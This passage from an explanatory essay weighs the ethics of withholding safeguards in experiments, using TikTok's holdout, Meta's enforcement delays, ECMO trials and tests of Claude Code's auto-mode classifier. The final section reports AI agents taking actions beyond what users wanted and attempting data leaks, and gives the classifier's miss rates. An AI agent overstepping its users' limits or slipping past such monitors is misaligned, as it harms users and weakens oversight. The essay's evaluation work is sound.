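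Later studies have not settled how general the aversion is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. People were most favourable to trials of new COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, perhaps because they knew nobody yet had the answer. The scenarios did not mention consent, but the researchers report separate work in which telling people that participants would consent reduced objections without eliminating them.

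Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis were more sceptical in 2023. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not generally in six others that changed the wording, the countries or the possible answers. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that changing so many things at once made it impossible to tell which of them mattered, and that some of the measures did show aversion. The original result is repeatable, but nobody can yet say which real experiments would provoke the same reaction.

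People's moral judgements may also be a poor guide to what they would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps poor households replace inefficient refrigerators. When asked which option was morally best, only 39% of participants picked a randomized comparison of two ways to encourage households to take part. But 72% of another group chose the experiment when they knew their choice might determine what happened to 200 households, as did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. The stakes were low, and participants could earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a selfish reason to want the information. They might have chosen differently if the experiment had left some households without a protection against injury.

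### What a reviewer can learn from public dislike

*Critical condition* found that participants accepted experiments involving deception, unequal outcomes and no consent, as long as the policies themselves seemed fine. Few ethicists would treat that approval as permission to deceive people, and disapproval presumably doesn't prove that an experiment is wrong either. The ratings in the hospital scenario are equally weak evidence that the director did wrong, because many of the same people would have let him choose the badge or the poster without any evidence.

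People's reasons for disliking an experiment are more useful than the dislike itself. Someone who complains of being a guinea pig may only be reacting to the word "experiment", but someone who asks why patients can't have both the badge and the poster has found a possible flaw in the design. A reviewer can look for objections like the second by showing the plan to some of the people it would affect. If they say one option is plainly worse, the investigators need evidence that it isn't.

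Public dislike also has practical consequences. Vogt and colleagues mention that a proposed trial of school reopening in Norway during the pandemic was abandoned for lack of support. People who discover that a company secretly switched off something they relied on may stop trusting its other protections, and an operator should take that loss of trust into account even if it thinks the reaction is irrational. Meyer and colleagues worry that officials who fear a backlash will either adopt untested policies or experiment in secret. Secrecy may delay the backlash, but it makes the reaction worse if people find out.

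Being open has drawbacks. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* reports a survey in which patients were less willing to join a trial when the researchers said they did not know which treatment was better. Telling users exactly when a filter is off could also change their behaviour or help an attacker. An operator can still announce in advance that it sometimes withholds protections at random, explain what kinds of harm this could cause, let people opt out, and publish the results. Users who read this notice and stay have not given informed consent to every experiment that follows, but they do know about the practice. Before starting, the operator could also write the explanation it will give to anyone who is harmed and show it to the reviewer.

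## Platforms that kept a safeguard from some users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tells the public that it sometimes delays acting on posts that break its rules so that it can measure the effect of its enforcement. TikTok gave no comparable notice when it kept a safeguard from about 15 million Americans. The public learned of that experiment from a news report in August 2026, more than four years after it began.

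### The TikTok holdout

TikTok's software chooses videos for each user by predicting what that person will watch. Someone who lingers on sad videos may soon see little else, a pattern often called a filter bubble. In 2021 the company changed the software to break up runs of similar videos that could be harmful when watched together. TikTok kept 10% of US users on the old version for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

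Most of what outsiders know about this comes from a 14-page document that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after journalists at Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. TikTok handed the document over in litigation and a court sealed it, so readers have to rely on Bloomberg's description.

The document concerns Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, reports that TikTok randomly selected his account for the control group on 25 January 2022 and that he died by suicide within a month. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke TikTok's rules. They explained that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect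 on this user by design". The rule-breaking videos were a separate failure, because TikTok's rules should have kept them from all users, whether or not they were in the test.

Nobody has shown that the assignment caused his death. Users who had the safeguard probably saw some of the same material, and nobody can observe what would have happened to him with a different feed. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 2,100 people in a group of 15 million would die by suicide each year whatever TikTok showed them, so one death in the control group is very weak evidence about the safeguard. But if the old feed raised that rate by even 1%, it would have caused about 21 deaths a year. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe its platform had caused any suicides, but the public evidence does not establish that it caused none.

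Reports differ on whether people in the control group ever had the safeguard. The Next Web describes them as staying on the old version, while Carville writes that TikTok switched the safeguard off. If Chase's account had it until 25 January, TikTok took it away from him. If not, TikTok left him out when it gave the safeguard to nearly everyone else. No shortage excused leaving him out, though that may sound milder than taking the safeguard away. TikTok could presumably have run the new software on 15 million more accounts at little extra cost.

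The reviewers recommended that control groups include less than 1% of users and that tests last seven days. They noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the change. Withholding it from 15 million people for a year would add up to about 5.5 billion person-days of exposure, more than 400 times the 12.6 million for 1.8 million people over a week. A seven-day test would also have given the safeguard to Chase's account around 1 February. It might have missed effects that take longer to appear, but TikTok's own reviewers evidently thought the company could run its tests with far less exposure.

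A former trust and safety team leader who worked at TikTok during the test told Bloomberg he had not known about it. He thought the control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not answer those criticisms directly. It calls the test routine and says it has since refined its methods.

### What a test of engagement can show

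TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would make people use the app less. According to the document, TikTok had to strike a "delicate balance" when it chose the size of the control group, because a smaller group would be safer but would make it harder to detect a change in how many people opened the app each day.

Daily use is a poor guide to safety. It might fall because the safeguard is working and teenagers who used to watch sad videos late at night now put the phone down, or because the new feed is dull. It might also stay the same whether the safeguard does a great deal of good or none. The safety information from a test that measures only engagement therefore cannot justify the test's risk. Such a test fails London's first condition, that every risk must be necessary for producing information that helps protect people's basic interests.

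The result might still have affected safety by changing what TikTok did next. If the company would have kept the safeguard whatever the result, the experiment put the control group at risk for the sake of a business forecast. If it would have dropped the safeguard after a large enough fall in use, the experiment could have left everyone less safe. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* raises the second possibility, but there is no public evidence that TikTok planned this.

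A defender of the test could reply that engineers often have to persuade colleagues who fear losing users. If a test shows that a safeguard reduces daily use by only 0.1%, the opposition may disappear, and the next safeguard may be easier to introduce. This is a real benefit, but it depends on an obstacle that the company created and could remove by accepting an uncertain drop in use. Another defence is that knowing how much a safeguard reduces engagement helps designers find a less annoying version. That is useful only if they also check that the new version still protects people.

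Recording engagement is reasonable in a test that has a better justification. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, describes a one-month comparison of three ways to slow the spread of viral posts in countries at risk of violence. The plan assigned 3% of users to the new limits and 1% to a control group. It mainly aimed to learn which limits best reduced inflammatory content and misinformation, although Facebook would also track how much people used the site. The control group was also in a better position than TikTok's, because most other users in those countries would not have the new limits either.

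The published reports do not establish whether TikTok measured exposure to harmful videos as well as daily use. If it did, the case for the test is stronger. But the company could have learned something about exposure without withholding the safeguard from anyone, by running both versions of the software for each user, showing only the safer feed and recording how the two differed. This would be an imperfect substitute, because what people watch affects what the software later recommends.

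Pixel Envy also finds it odd that TikTok gave the change to 90% of users, when companies usually try a new feature on a small group first. The split suggests that TikTok expected the change to help, but doesn't prove that the company knew it would. There was room for doubt, because most of the videos in Chase's feed broke no rules and some people may find comfort in hearing from others who feel as they do. But even if experts disagreed about the safeguard, Freedman required a trial to have a good chance of settling the disagreement, and a count of daily users could not have done that.

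### The senators' letter and the lawsuits

On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok's executives (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). They accepted that companies commonly test whether safety measures work, but objected that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and included minors in its test. The senators had questioned TikTok about harmful recommendations at a hearing in October 2021. That December, the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. According to the senators, it did not disclose that 10% of users would go without the protection.

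The senators gave TikTok until 1 September to answer 13 questions, including whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, how many minors were in each group and what the test had shown about the safeguard's effectiveness. Blackburn has said that the senators' Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors, would help prevent such experiments. A Senate committee approved the bill on 5 August, but Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, considers it unlikely to pass this session.

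New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the holdout to an existing lawsuit against TikTok, and the new allegations became public on 7 October. Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, quote her claim that TikTok gave these users an experience it had made "less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. That denial could be true if the new features do not work, but it would then be hard for TikTok to cite them as evidence that it protects people.

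The lawsuit also describes a different kind of experiment. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) gives more detail. TikTok's Algo Refresh tool lets people reset their recommendations, which some do to escape harmful videos. According to the lawsuit, in 2023 the company gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, and let them believe it had worked. It then compared the two groups' time on the site and the advertising revenue they brought in. A product manager had objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

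A placebo can have a good scientific purpose here, because it separates the effect of the reset from that of deciding to change one's habits. But patients in a placebo trial normally know that they may receive a placebo. If the allegations are true, these users had asked for a protection and TikTok led them to think they had it, so they had no reason to look for another. This seems worse than the original holdout, even though it involved far fewer people.

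Courts have not decided whether the original holdout was lawful. Chase's parents sued TikTok in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending. The holdout might matter to arguments about Section 230, because TikTok's own software, not another user, determined who had the safeguard. More states are suing. In November 2026, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office announced a case about the app's design and TikTok's statements about safety (*Attorney General Neronha sues TikTok for addictive design and deceptive safety claims*).

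### Meta's delayed enforcement

Meta withholds enforcement from some posts, rather than withholding a safeguard from some users. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* explains that the company temporarily takes no action on a small subset of rule-breaking posts, which it uses as a baseline for measuring how well enforcement reduces the prevalence of hate speech and other prohibited content. Meta eventually acts on these posts, and it never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

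Meta's page, updated on 9 March 2026, limits the delay to 28 days. An undated version that is otherwise almost identical gives the limit as 7 days. The undated version is probably older, so the 28-day limit appears to be current. If so, Meta has quadrupled the maximum delay, and the page does not explain why.

| | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Protection withheld | A change that breaks up runs of similar videos | Prompt action on some rule-breaking posts |
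| Size | 10% of US users, about 15 million | A "small subset" of posts, with no figure |
| Longest duration | Up to a year | 28 days for each post |
| Minors | Included | Not mentioned |
| Most severe content | Suicide videos not excluded, according to a former employee | Never delayed |
| Outcome measured | Daily use and other business measures | Effect of enforcement on prohibited content |
| Disclosure | Testing announced, but not the control group | Practice described publicly, without results |
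| Independent review | None reported | None mentioned |

Meta's approach looks better on most of these points, especially the outcome it measures. It also spreads the risk differently. A TikTok user in the control group went without the safeguard every time they opened the app, whereas a Facebook user may see a few held-out posts while Meta still enforces its rules on the rest. This difference matters when harm builds up, as it might for someone who sees hundreds of sad videos a day.

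Spreading the risk helps much less when a single post can do the damage. If a held-out post bullies a teenager by name, it makes little difference to that teenager that Meta removed thousands of others. The teenager is a bystander to the experiment and cannot opt out. Meta's page gives only one example of a severe violation, so a reader cannot tell whether threats, bullying or encouragement of suicide would also be exempt. Excluding minors would also be difficult, because a held-out post by one adult about another can still reach children unless Meta hides it from their accounts.

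The 28-day limit may also be less protective than it sounds, because posts often get most of their views soon after they appear. Suppose a post would get 1,000 views if left up, 900 of them in the first week. Removing it after seven days would prevent only the last 100 views, so extending the delay to 28 days would add at most 100 views and similarly little information. For posts that spread slowly, the extension could add much more of both. A reviewer should ask Meta which kind of post it had in mind when it chose 28 days.

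A limit on each post does not limit the whole programme either, because Meta can hold out new posts every day. TikTok's proposed seven-day limit has the same weakness. A company could run 52 such tests in a year, each with a different 1% of users, and more than half of its users would spend a week without the safeguard. The senators asked TikTok for the total number of people it had placed in such experiments since January 2021, which is a better question than the size of any one test.

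Meta's method also limits what it can learn. Since almost anyone might see a held-out post, there may be no clearly unprotected group to compare with a protected one. Meta can count how many extra people saw a piece of hate speech, but it can't easily find out how the post affected them. TikTok's method could have measured such effects, for instance by surveying both groups about their mood, but it would have exposed particular people to more risk. Meta's comparison is reliable only if it picks the held-out posts at random, and Meta does not specify on its page whether it does. If moderators picked posts that seemed harmless, enforcement would look less useful than it is.

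### The case for withholding a safeguard

Meta's published figures show why a company might need a holdout. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits AI models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but before-and-after figures cannot confirm them. Enforcement might have prevented a larger rise in violent content or made no difference.

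Untested safeguards can also survive because they are good publicity. In their letter, the senators cite disclosures from a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, which they say indicated that TikTok executives knew some of their safety tools were ineffective but found them useful as talking points. Rigorous testing, with published results, would make it harder to promote ineffective tools this way. So the senators have good reason to want more experiments on platform safety, though fewer like TikTok's.

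The kind of backlash Meyer and colleagues worried about could also discourage useful experiments. A company that withholds a new safeguard from 10% of users can be accused of deliberately making them less safe. It could avoid that accusation by never building the safeguard, since there would be no control group for a journalist to discover. Lawmakers could require companies to show in advance what they could learn about safety from a holdout, and to publish what they learned, rather than treat every holdout as misconduct.

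TikTok could have run a test that met this standard. It could have recruited adults who agreed to go without the safeguard briefly, compared how concentrated their feeds became and asked them about their mood. Its software must have been able to detect runs of potentially harmful videos in order to break them up. TikTok could have kept that detection running in the control group and restored the full safeguard to any account whose feed showed too many of them. Analysts could still have counted those people in their original group, as Sherman and Berk did in Minneapolis. This would probably have made the estimate of the safeguard's benefit somewhat too low, but the people who most needed protection would have been in less danger.

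## Counting the harm and deciding when to stop

The number of cases an experiment needs depends on how common the harm is and how much the safeguard reduces it. An operator can estimate both in advance and then work out roughly how many people the experiment will hurt. TikTok's reviewers proposed limiting control groups to a percentage of users, but the number of cases needed does not depend on how many users the company has.

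### The price of an answer

Suppose an operator tests a filter by releasing a random share of the suspicious actions it would have blocked. The operator guesses that 2% of released actions will do harm, and that 0.5% of blocked ones will still lead to the same harm by another route. If p₁ and p₂ are these two rates, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

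The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², and it depends on the error rates the operator will accept. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless filter would have a 5% chance of producing an apparent difference. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if the guesses are right. The formula gives 857 cases per group. About 17 of the released actions would do harm, compared with 4 of the blocked ones, so the experiment would cause about 13 extra harms.

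It costs more to find out how much harm the released actions do. To estimate a rate p to within d in either direction, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating the 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 releases, and about 60 of them do harm. About 15 of those harms would have happened anyway, so about 45 are extra.

| Aim of the experiment | Releases | Harms among them | Extra harms |
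|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 2% versus 0.5%, equal groups | 857 | 17 | 13 |
| The same, with ten blocked cases per release | 700 | 14 | 11 |
| Detect 2% versus 1.25%, equal groups | 4,460 | 89 | 33 |
| Detect 0.2% versus 0.05%, equal groups | 8,700 | 17 | 13 |
| Estimate the 2% rate to within 0.5 points | 3,000 | 60 | 45 |

Following up more blocked cases (second row) reduces the number of releases and hurts nobody, because the filter would have blocked those actions anyway. Testing a filter that prevents half as much harm (third row) causes more than twice as many extra harms. When the harm is ten times rarer (fourth row), the operator needs ten times as many releases, but the number of extra harms stays the same.

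### When nothing goes wrong

The operator may release 3,000 actions and see no harm. If each release has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that all n releases are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 harmless releases are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the operator then switched the filter off and a million similar actions ran, they could cause 1,000 harms.

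Even that limit holds only if the operator would have noticed any harm and future actions resemble the ones in the experiment. Attackers may try much harder once they know the filter is gone.

### What the answer is worth

An experiment has practical value only if its result might change what someone does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter is useless. The operator expects it to block another million actions, and each block wastes $2 of somebody's time. If the operator would otherwise keep the filter, the answer is worth

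0.10 × 1,000,000 × $2 = $200,000

The experiment passes if each of the 13 extra harms costs less than about $15,400. At $5,000 per harm, the total is $65,000 and the experiment passes, but at $50,000 per harm, the total is $650,000 and it fails.

The $200,000 is a maximum, because it assumes that the experiment's result is always right. With 80% power, the experiment will fail to detect a working filter one time in five, so a non-significant result would raise the chance that the filter is useless only from 10% to about 35%. At $5,000 per harm, a working filter saves an average of $75 per block and costs $2, so the operator should keep it unless it is almost certainly useless. Scrapping a working filter because of a non-significant result would lead to 15,000 harms over the next million actions. About 17 harms in each group would be much stronger evidence that the filter is useless, since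 a working one should allow only about 4 among the blocked cases.

A more precise estimate may not be worth having either. At $5,000 per harm, the filter justifies its cost if it prevents at least one harm in every 2,500 blocks. If the operator already has good evidence that it prevents far more than that, the exact figure would not change the decision, so there is no reason to cause 45 extra harms instead of 13 to learn it.

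This calculation also favours large companies, which is troubling. The answer becomes more valuable as the number of future blocks grows, while the number of harms needed to get it stays the same. With 100 million future blocks, the answer would be worth $20 million, and the experiment would pass even if each of the 13 harms cost $1.5 million. Harms that costly might well be deaths or permanent injuries, so limits like London's and the Helsinki rule's are also needed.

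A favourable total also doesn't show who bears the harms. The operator and its customers save $2 a block, while the 13 harms may fall on bystanders who get no benefit. The operator could compensate the people harmed, but while this would work reasonably well for a $5,000 loss, it would not for a death.

### Rare catastrophes

If one harm in 1,000 is a catastrophe, the chance that 60 harms include at least one is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. The operator will therefore probably finish the 3,000 releases without observing a catastrophe. Observing one would mean causing it, and to have a 95% chance of doing so, the operator would have to release 150,000 actions and accept about 3,000 harms.

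Catastrophes can also change whether the experiment is financially justified, even if none appear in the data. If they cost $45 million each and all other harms cost $5,000, the average harm costs about $50,000, the figure at which the experiment failed the financial test. But an operator who has seen only ordinary harms would use the $5,000 figure and approve the experiment.

A reviewer cannot rely on the experiment, or on a short record of past harms, to reveal the worst case. Someone has to work out what each kind of action could do and exclude from the experiment any that could cause a catastrophe. The result will then provide little evidence of how well the filter stops those actions, though stopping them may be the main reason for having it.

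### Letting the results change the odds

The operator's guesses may be wrong. If 10% of releases do harm rather than 2%, about 86 of the 857 releases will do harm. Checking the results as they arrive lets investigators stop once the evidence looks convincing, but each check adds a chance of mistaking random variation for a real effect. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Investigators therefore set a stopping rule in advance, which may require stronger evidence at early checks or limit the number of harms. They can also use an adaptive design, which gives later participants a better chance of receiving whichever option has done better so far.

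Doctors tried both approaches with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood outside the body to give damaged lungs time to recover. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett of the University of Michigan and his colleagues had reported that 28 of 40 dying newborns weighing over 2 kg survived with ECMO. They believed that at least 80% of such babies would die with conventional treatment, mainly ventilators and drugs. They felt compelled to run a randomized trial but did not want to deny half the babies a treatment that might save their lives.

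Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their solution as drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for each treatment. Each baby received the treatment on the ball drawn, which then went back in. If a baby survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, the statisticians added an ECMO ball. If a baby had died on ECMO or survived on conventional treatment, they would have added a conventional ball.

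The first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The urn now held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight babies were all assigned to ECMO and survived. The chance of eight ECMO assignments in a row was 3 in 11, assuming ECMO saved every baby who got it. The rule was to stop randomizing once the statisticians had added ten balls of one kind, and two more babies then received ECMO. In total, all 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one baby who didn't receive it died.

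The design gave only one baby the treatment the doctors expected to fail, but that left a very weak comparison group, and the baby was the sickest in the trial. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. The trial also counted babies as survivors once they left hospital, and three of the 11 survivors died later, one of them after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO. An adaptive design can respond only to results that arrive quickly, so it may steer people towards a treatment that causes harm later.

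### Four deaths in Boston

Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains why doctors at two Harvard hospitals wanted another trial. They worried about brain haemorrhages and did not think the Michigan result justified routine use of ECMO. But they knew that 11 of 13 babies with severe high blood pressure in the lungs had died at their own hospitals in 1982 and 1983. They decided to randomize babies equally until four had died in either group, and then give every later baby the other treatment.

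The limit of four deaths was a compromise. If ECMO raised survival from 20% to 80%, a limit of three deaths would give the trial 55% power, four would give 77% and five 84%. The trial reached its limit after 19 babies, and the next 20 all received ECMO. The table lists the deaths in this trial, the Michigan trial and a later British one.

| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional treatment |
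|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomized phase, 1989 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, after randomization stopped | 1 of 20 | No babies |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The difference among the 19 randomized babies had a P value of 0.054, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Ware, the trial's statistician, calculated that someone who began by thinking ECMO equally likely to be better, worse or no different should, after this result, put the chance that it was better at 89% and the chance that it was worse at 1%. He thought it would be hard to justify randomizing any more babies.

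The trial also showed that a comparison with old records alone could have greatly exaggerated the benefit of ECMO. Only 40% of the babies on conventional treatment died, compared with 85% of the 13 babies in the earlier records. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but Ware acknowledges that the investigators had searched the records for a group with high mortality.

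### Too late or too early

Some statisticians thought the Harvard trial should never have started. In *Comment*, Berry (1989) argued that there was already ample evidence for ECMO, and that a little remaining uncertainty, or a minority of doubters, could not justify giving babies a treatment their doctors thought inferior. He also found a flaw in the stopping rule. If four of the first six babies on conventional treatment and three of the first four on ECMO had died, the trial would have switched everyone to ECMO, even though a higher proportion of babies were dying with it. Berry wanted investigators to keep weighing what they might gain by continuing against what they might lose, which amounts to repeating the $200,000 calculation as results come in.

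Others thought the trial had stopped too soon. Ware revealed in his reply to his critics that, halfway through the second phase, his team asked two newborn specialists and two statisticians to review the study. All four advised the team to resume randomization, because ECMO might still cause long-term damage and the evidence on deaths was not conclusive, but the team refused.

Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, quotes the statistician Stuart Pocock, who argued that stopping early may have harmed babies around the world, because if ECMO worked, the lack of solid evidence could have kept it from them. Worrall thinks the dispute depends on what counts as good evidence. If only properly randomized trials count, doctors had no good evidence for ECMO when the Harvard trial began. If the earlier results count too, it may have been wrong to assign any baby to conventional treatment,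 even in Michigan. Worrall leans towards the second view, but the Harvard records are a good reason to be cautious about it.

Parents had no say in how much evidence was enough. In both American trials, doctors asked for consent only from parents whose babies the draw had assigned to ECMO, and did not tell the other parents about the trial. Ware defended this as compassionate, since the Harvard hospitals would not provide ECMO outside the trial and discussing it would have added to the parents' distress. He admitted it conflicted with openness. Berry objected that it kept potentially life-saving information from people who could have used it. His objection seems right, because parents who knew about ECMO could at least have asked whether another hospital would provide it.

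The British trial enrolled 185 babies with a wider range of lung conditions at 55 hospitals. According to *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), the steering committee stopped recruitment early on the advice of an independent data monitoring committee. By then, about 24 more babies had died in the conventional group than would have died at the ECMO group's rate. In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (2002), Elbourne, Field and Mugford combined these three trials with another small American one and estimated that ECMO prevented one death for every three babies treated, with no increase in severe disability among survivors.

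The later history partly supports Pocock. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that American hospitals adopted ECMO rapidly, but that the poor quality of the first two trials slowed its spread elsewhere. *The Story of ECMO*, however, calls the Michigan trial the critical one. A larger Harvard trial might have persuaded British doctors sooner, but they might still have needed their own trial because they also wanted to know about long-term disability and cost. Four-year follow-up of the British babies provided most of the evidence on disability.

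When estimating the harm from an experiment, a reviewer should include the chance that someone will have to repeat it. A trial that hurts four people and convinces nobody may lead to more harm in the end than one that hurts ten and settles the question.

### Choosing a rule for the filter

*Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces adaptive designs back to 1933. These designs are now very popular in machine learning but rare in medicine, where some statisticians recommend them and others advise against ever using them. They can reduce the number of people who get the worse option, but may require more participants overall to reach the same statistical power. In *Beyond ATE*, Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) prove that beyond a certain point, an experimenter cannot reduce the losses during an experiment without making its estimates less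 accurate.

They also assume that the mix of cases stays the same over time, which is doubtful for a filter that faces attackers. Suppose the operator releases half the suspicious actions in the first week and, as evidence for the filter builds up, only a tenth in the second. If more skilful attacks arrive in the second week, most of them will be in the blocked group, and the filter will look worse than it is. Comparing cases only within the same week would correct for this, but the second week would have few releases to compare. A fixed ratio of ten blocked cases to each release avoids the problem and still reduces the extra harms from 13 to about 11.

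The odds can also depend on how much each person stands to lose. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for services with waiting lists, such as public housing. Its design randomly assigns applicants to higher- or lower-priority queues, but gives those in greatest need a better chance of a high-priority place. An operator could similarly make a release less likely when the possible harm is more serious, provided that it records the odds for each case and accounts for them in the analysis.

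Whatever the odds, a limit on harms protects people if the operator's guesses are too optimistic. If the operator stops after ten harms among the released actions and the true rate is 10%, the experiment would end after about 100 releases, before most of the 86 harms happen. To avoid the flaw that Berry found, the operator should treat reaching this limit as a reason to stop releasing actions, not as proof that the filter works.

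The limit is useful only if people discover harms quickly. If the operator releases 100 actions a day and victims take a month to notice a theft, the operator will have finished all 857 releases before the first report arrives. The operator would have to release a small batch, wait a month and then decide whether to release another. The independent committee's role in the British trial suggests that someone with no stake in the result should make that decision.

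## What can be learned about agent safeguards without letting harmful actions run

An experiment that lets dangerous actions run fails London's first condition if a harmless method can measure the safeguard well enough, because the risk is then unnecessary. Harmless methods are easier to find for AI agents than in medicine. An operator can run an agent on a copy of a computer, where it can delete every file without hurting anyone, whereas doctors could not try oxygen on a copy of a premature baby. Operators can also test a safeguard on a dangerous command that will never run, or ask experts about commands it has already blocked.

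### How auto mode works

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before most steps that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, often without paying close attention. Auto mode replaces the requests with a classifier, a separate AI model that checks actions before they run.

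Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project, go ahead without this check. For the rest, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again, reasoning step by step. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

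According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan were starting in auto mode by 12 November. An operator who withheld auto mode now would be removing a protection already in use.

Anthropic published its first error rates for the classifier in March 2026. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

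Even if the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would stop a dangerous action.

### Planting dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

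The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers also caught fewer commands as a session went on, rejecting about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. But the code was not their own, so they had less reason to worry about it than a developer responsible for a company's database. These influences might considerably change the share of commands testers caught, which was 13.6%, but they would have needed to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier.

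A catch rate does not measure how much harm the classifier prevents. The study gave every tester one dangerous command, but in real use an agent might propose one in every 100 sessions or one in every 10,000. The catch rate would be 89% in both cases, but the classifier would have 100 times as many chances to prevent harm in the first. Some dangerous commands would also do no damage even if they ran.

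The catch rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the classifier on tasks that made the user's goal clear but not how far the agent was allowed to go.

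| Dangerous actions in the test | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Commands planted before testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Anthropic ran or commissioned every test in this table except the last. The company chose which tests to run and publish and had a product to promote, though that does not make its results wrong. Ji and colleagues attribute their much higher figure to the kind of task, and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's. Part of the gap comes from edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. A reviewer who sees a single catch rate should therefore ask how closely the test cases resemble what the agent will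 do in practice.

### Running the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which an agent's actions cannot affect anything outside. An operator can run the same task there with and without the safeguard and compare the results. This comes much closer to measuring the safeguard's effect than a catch rate does.

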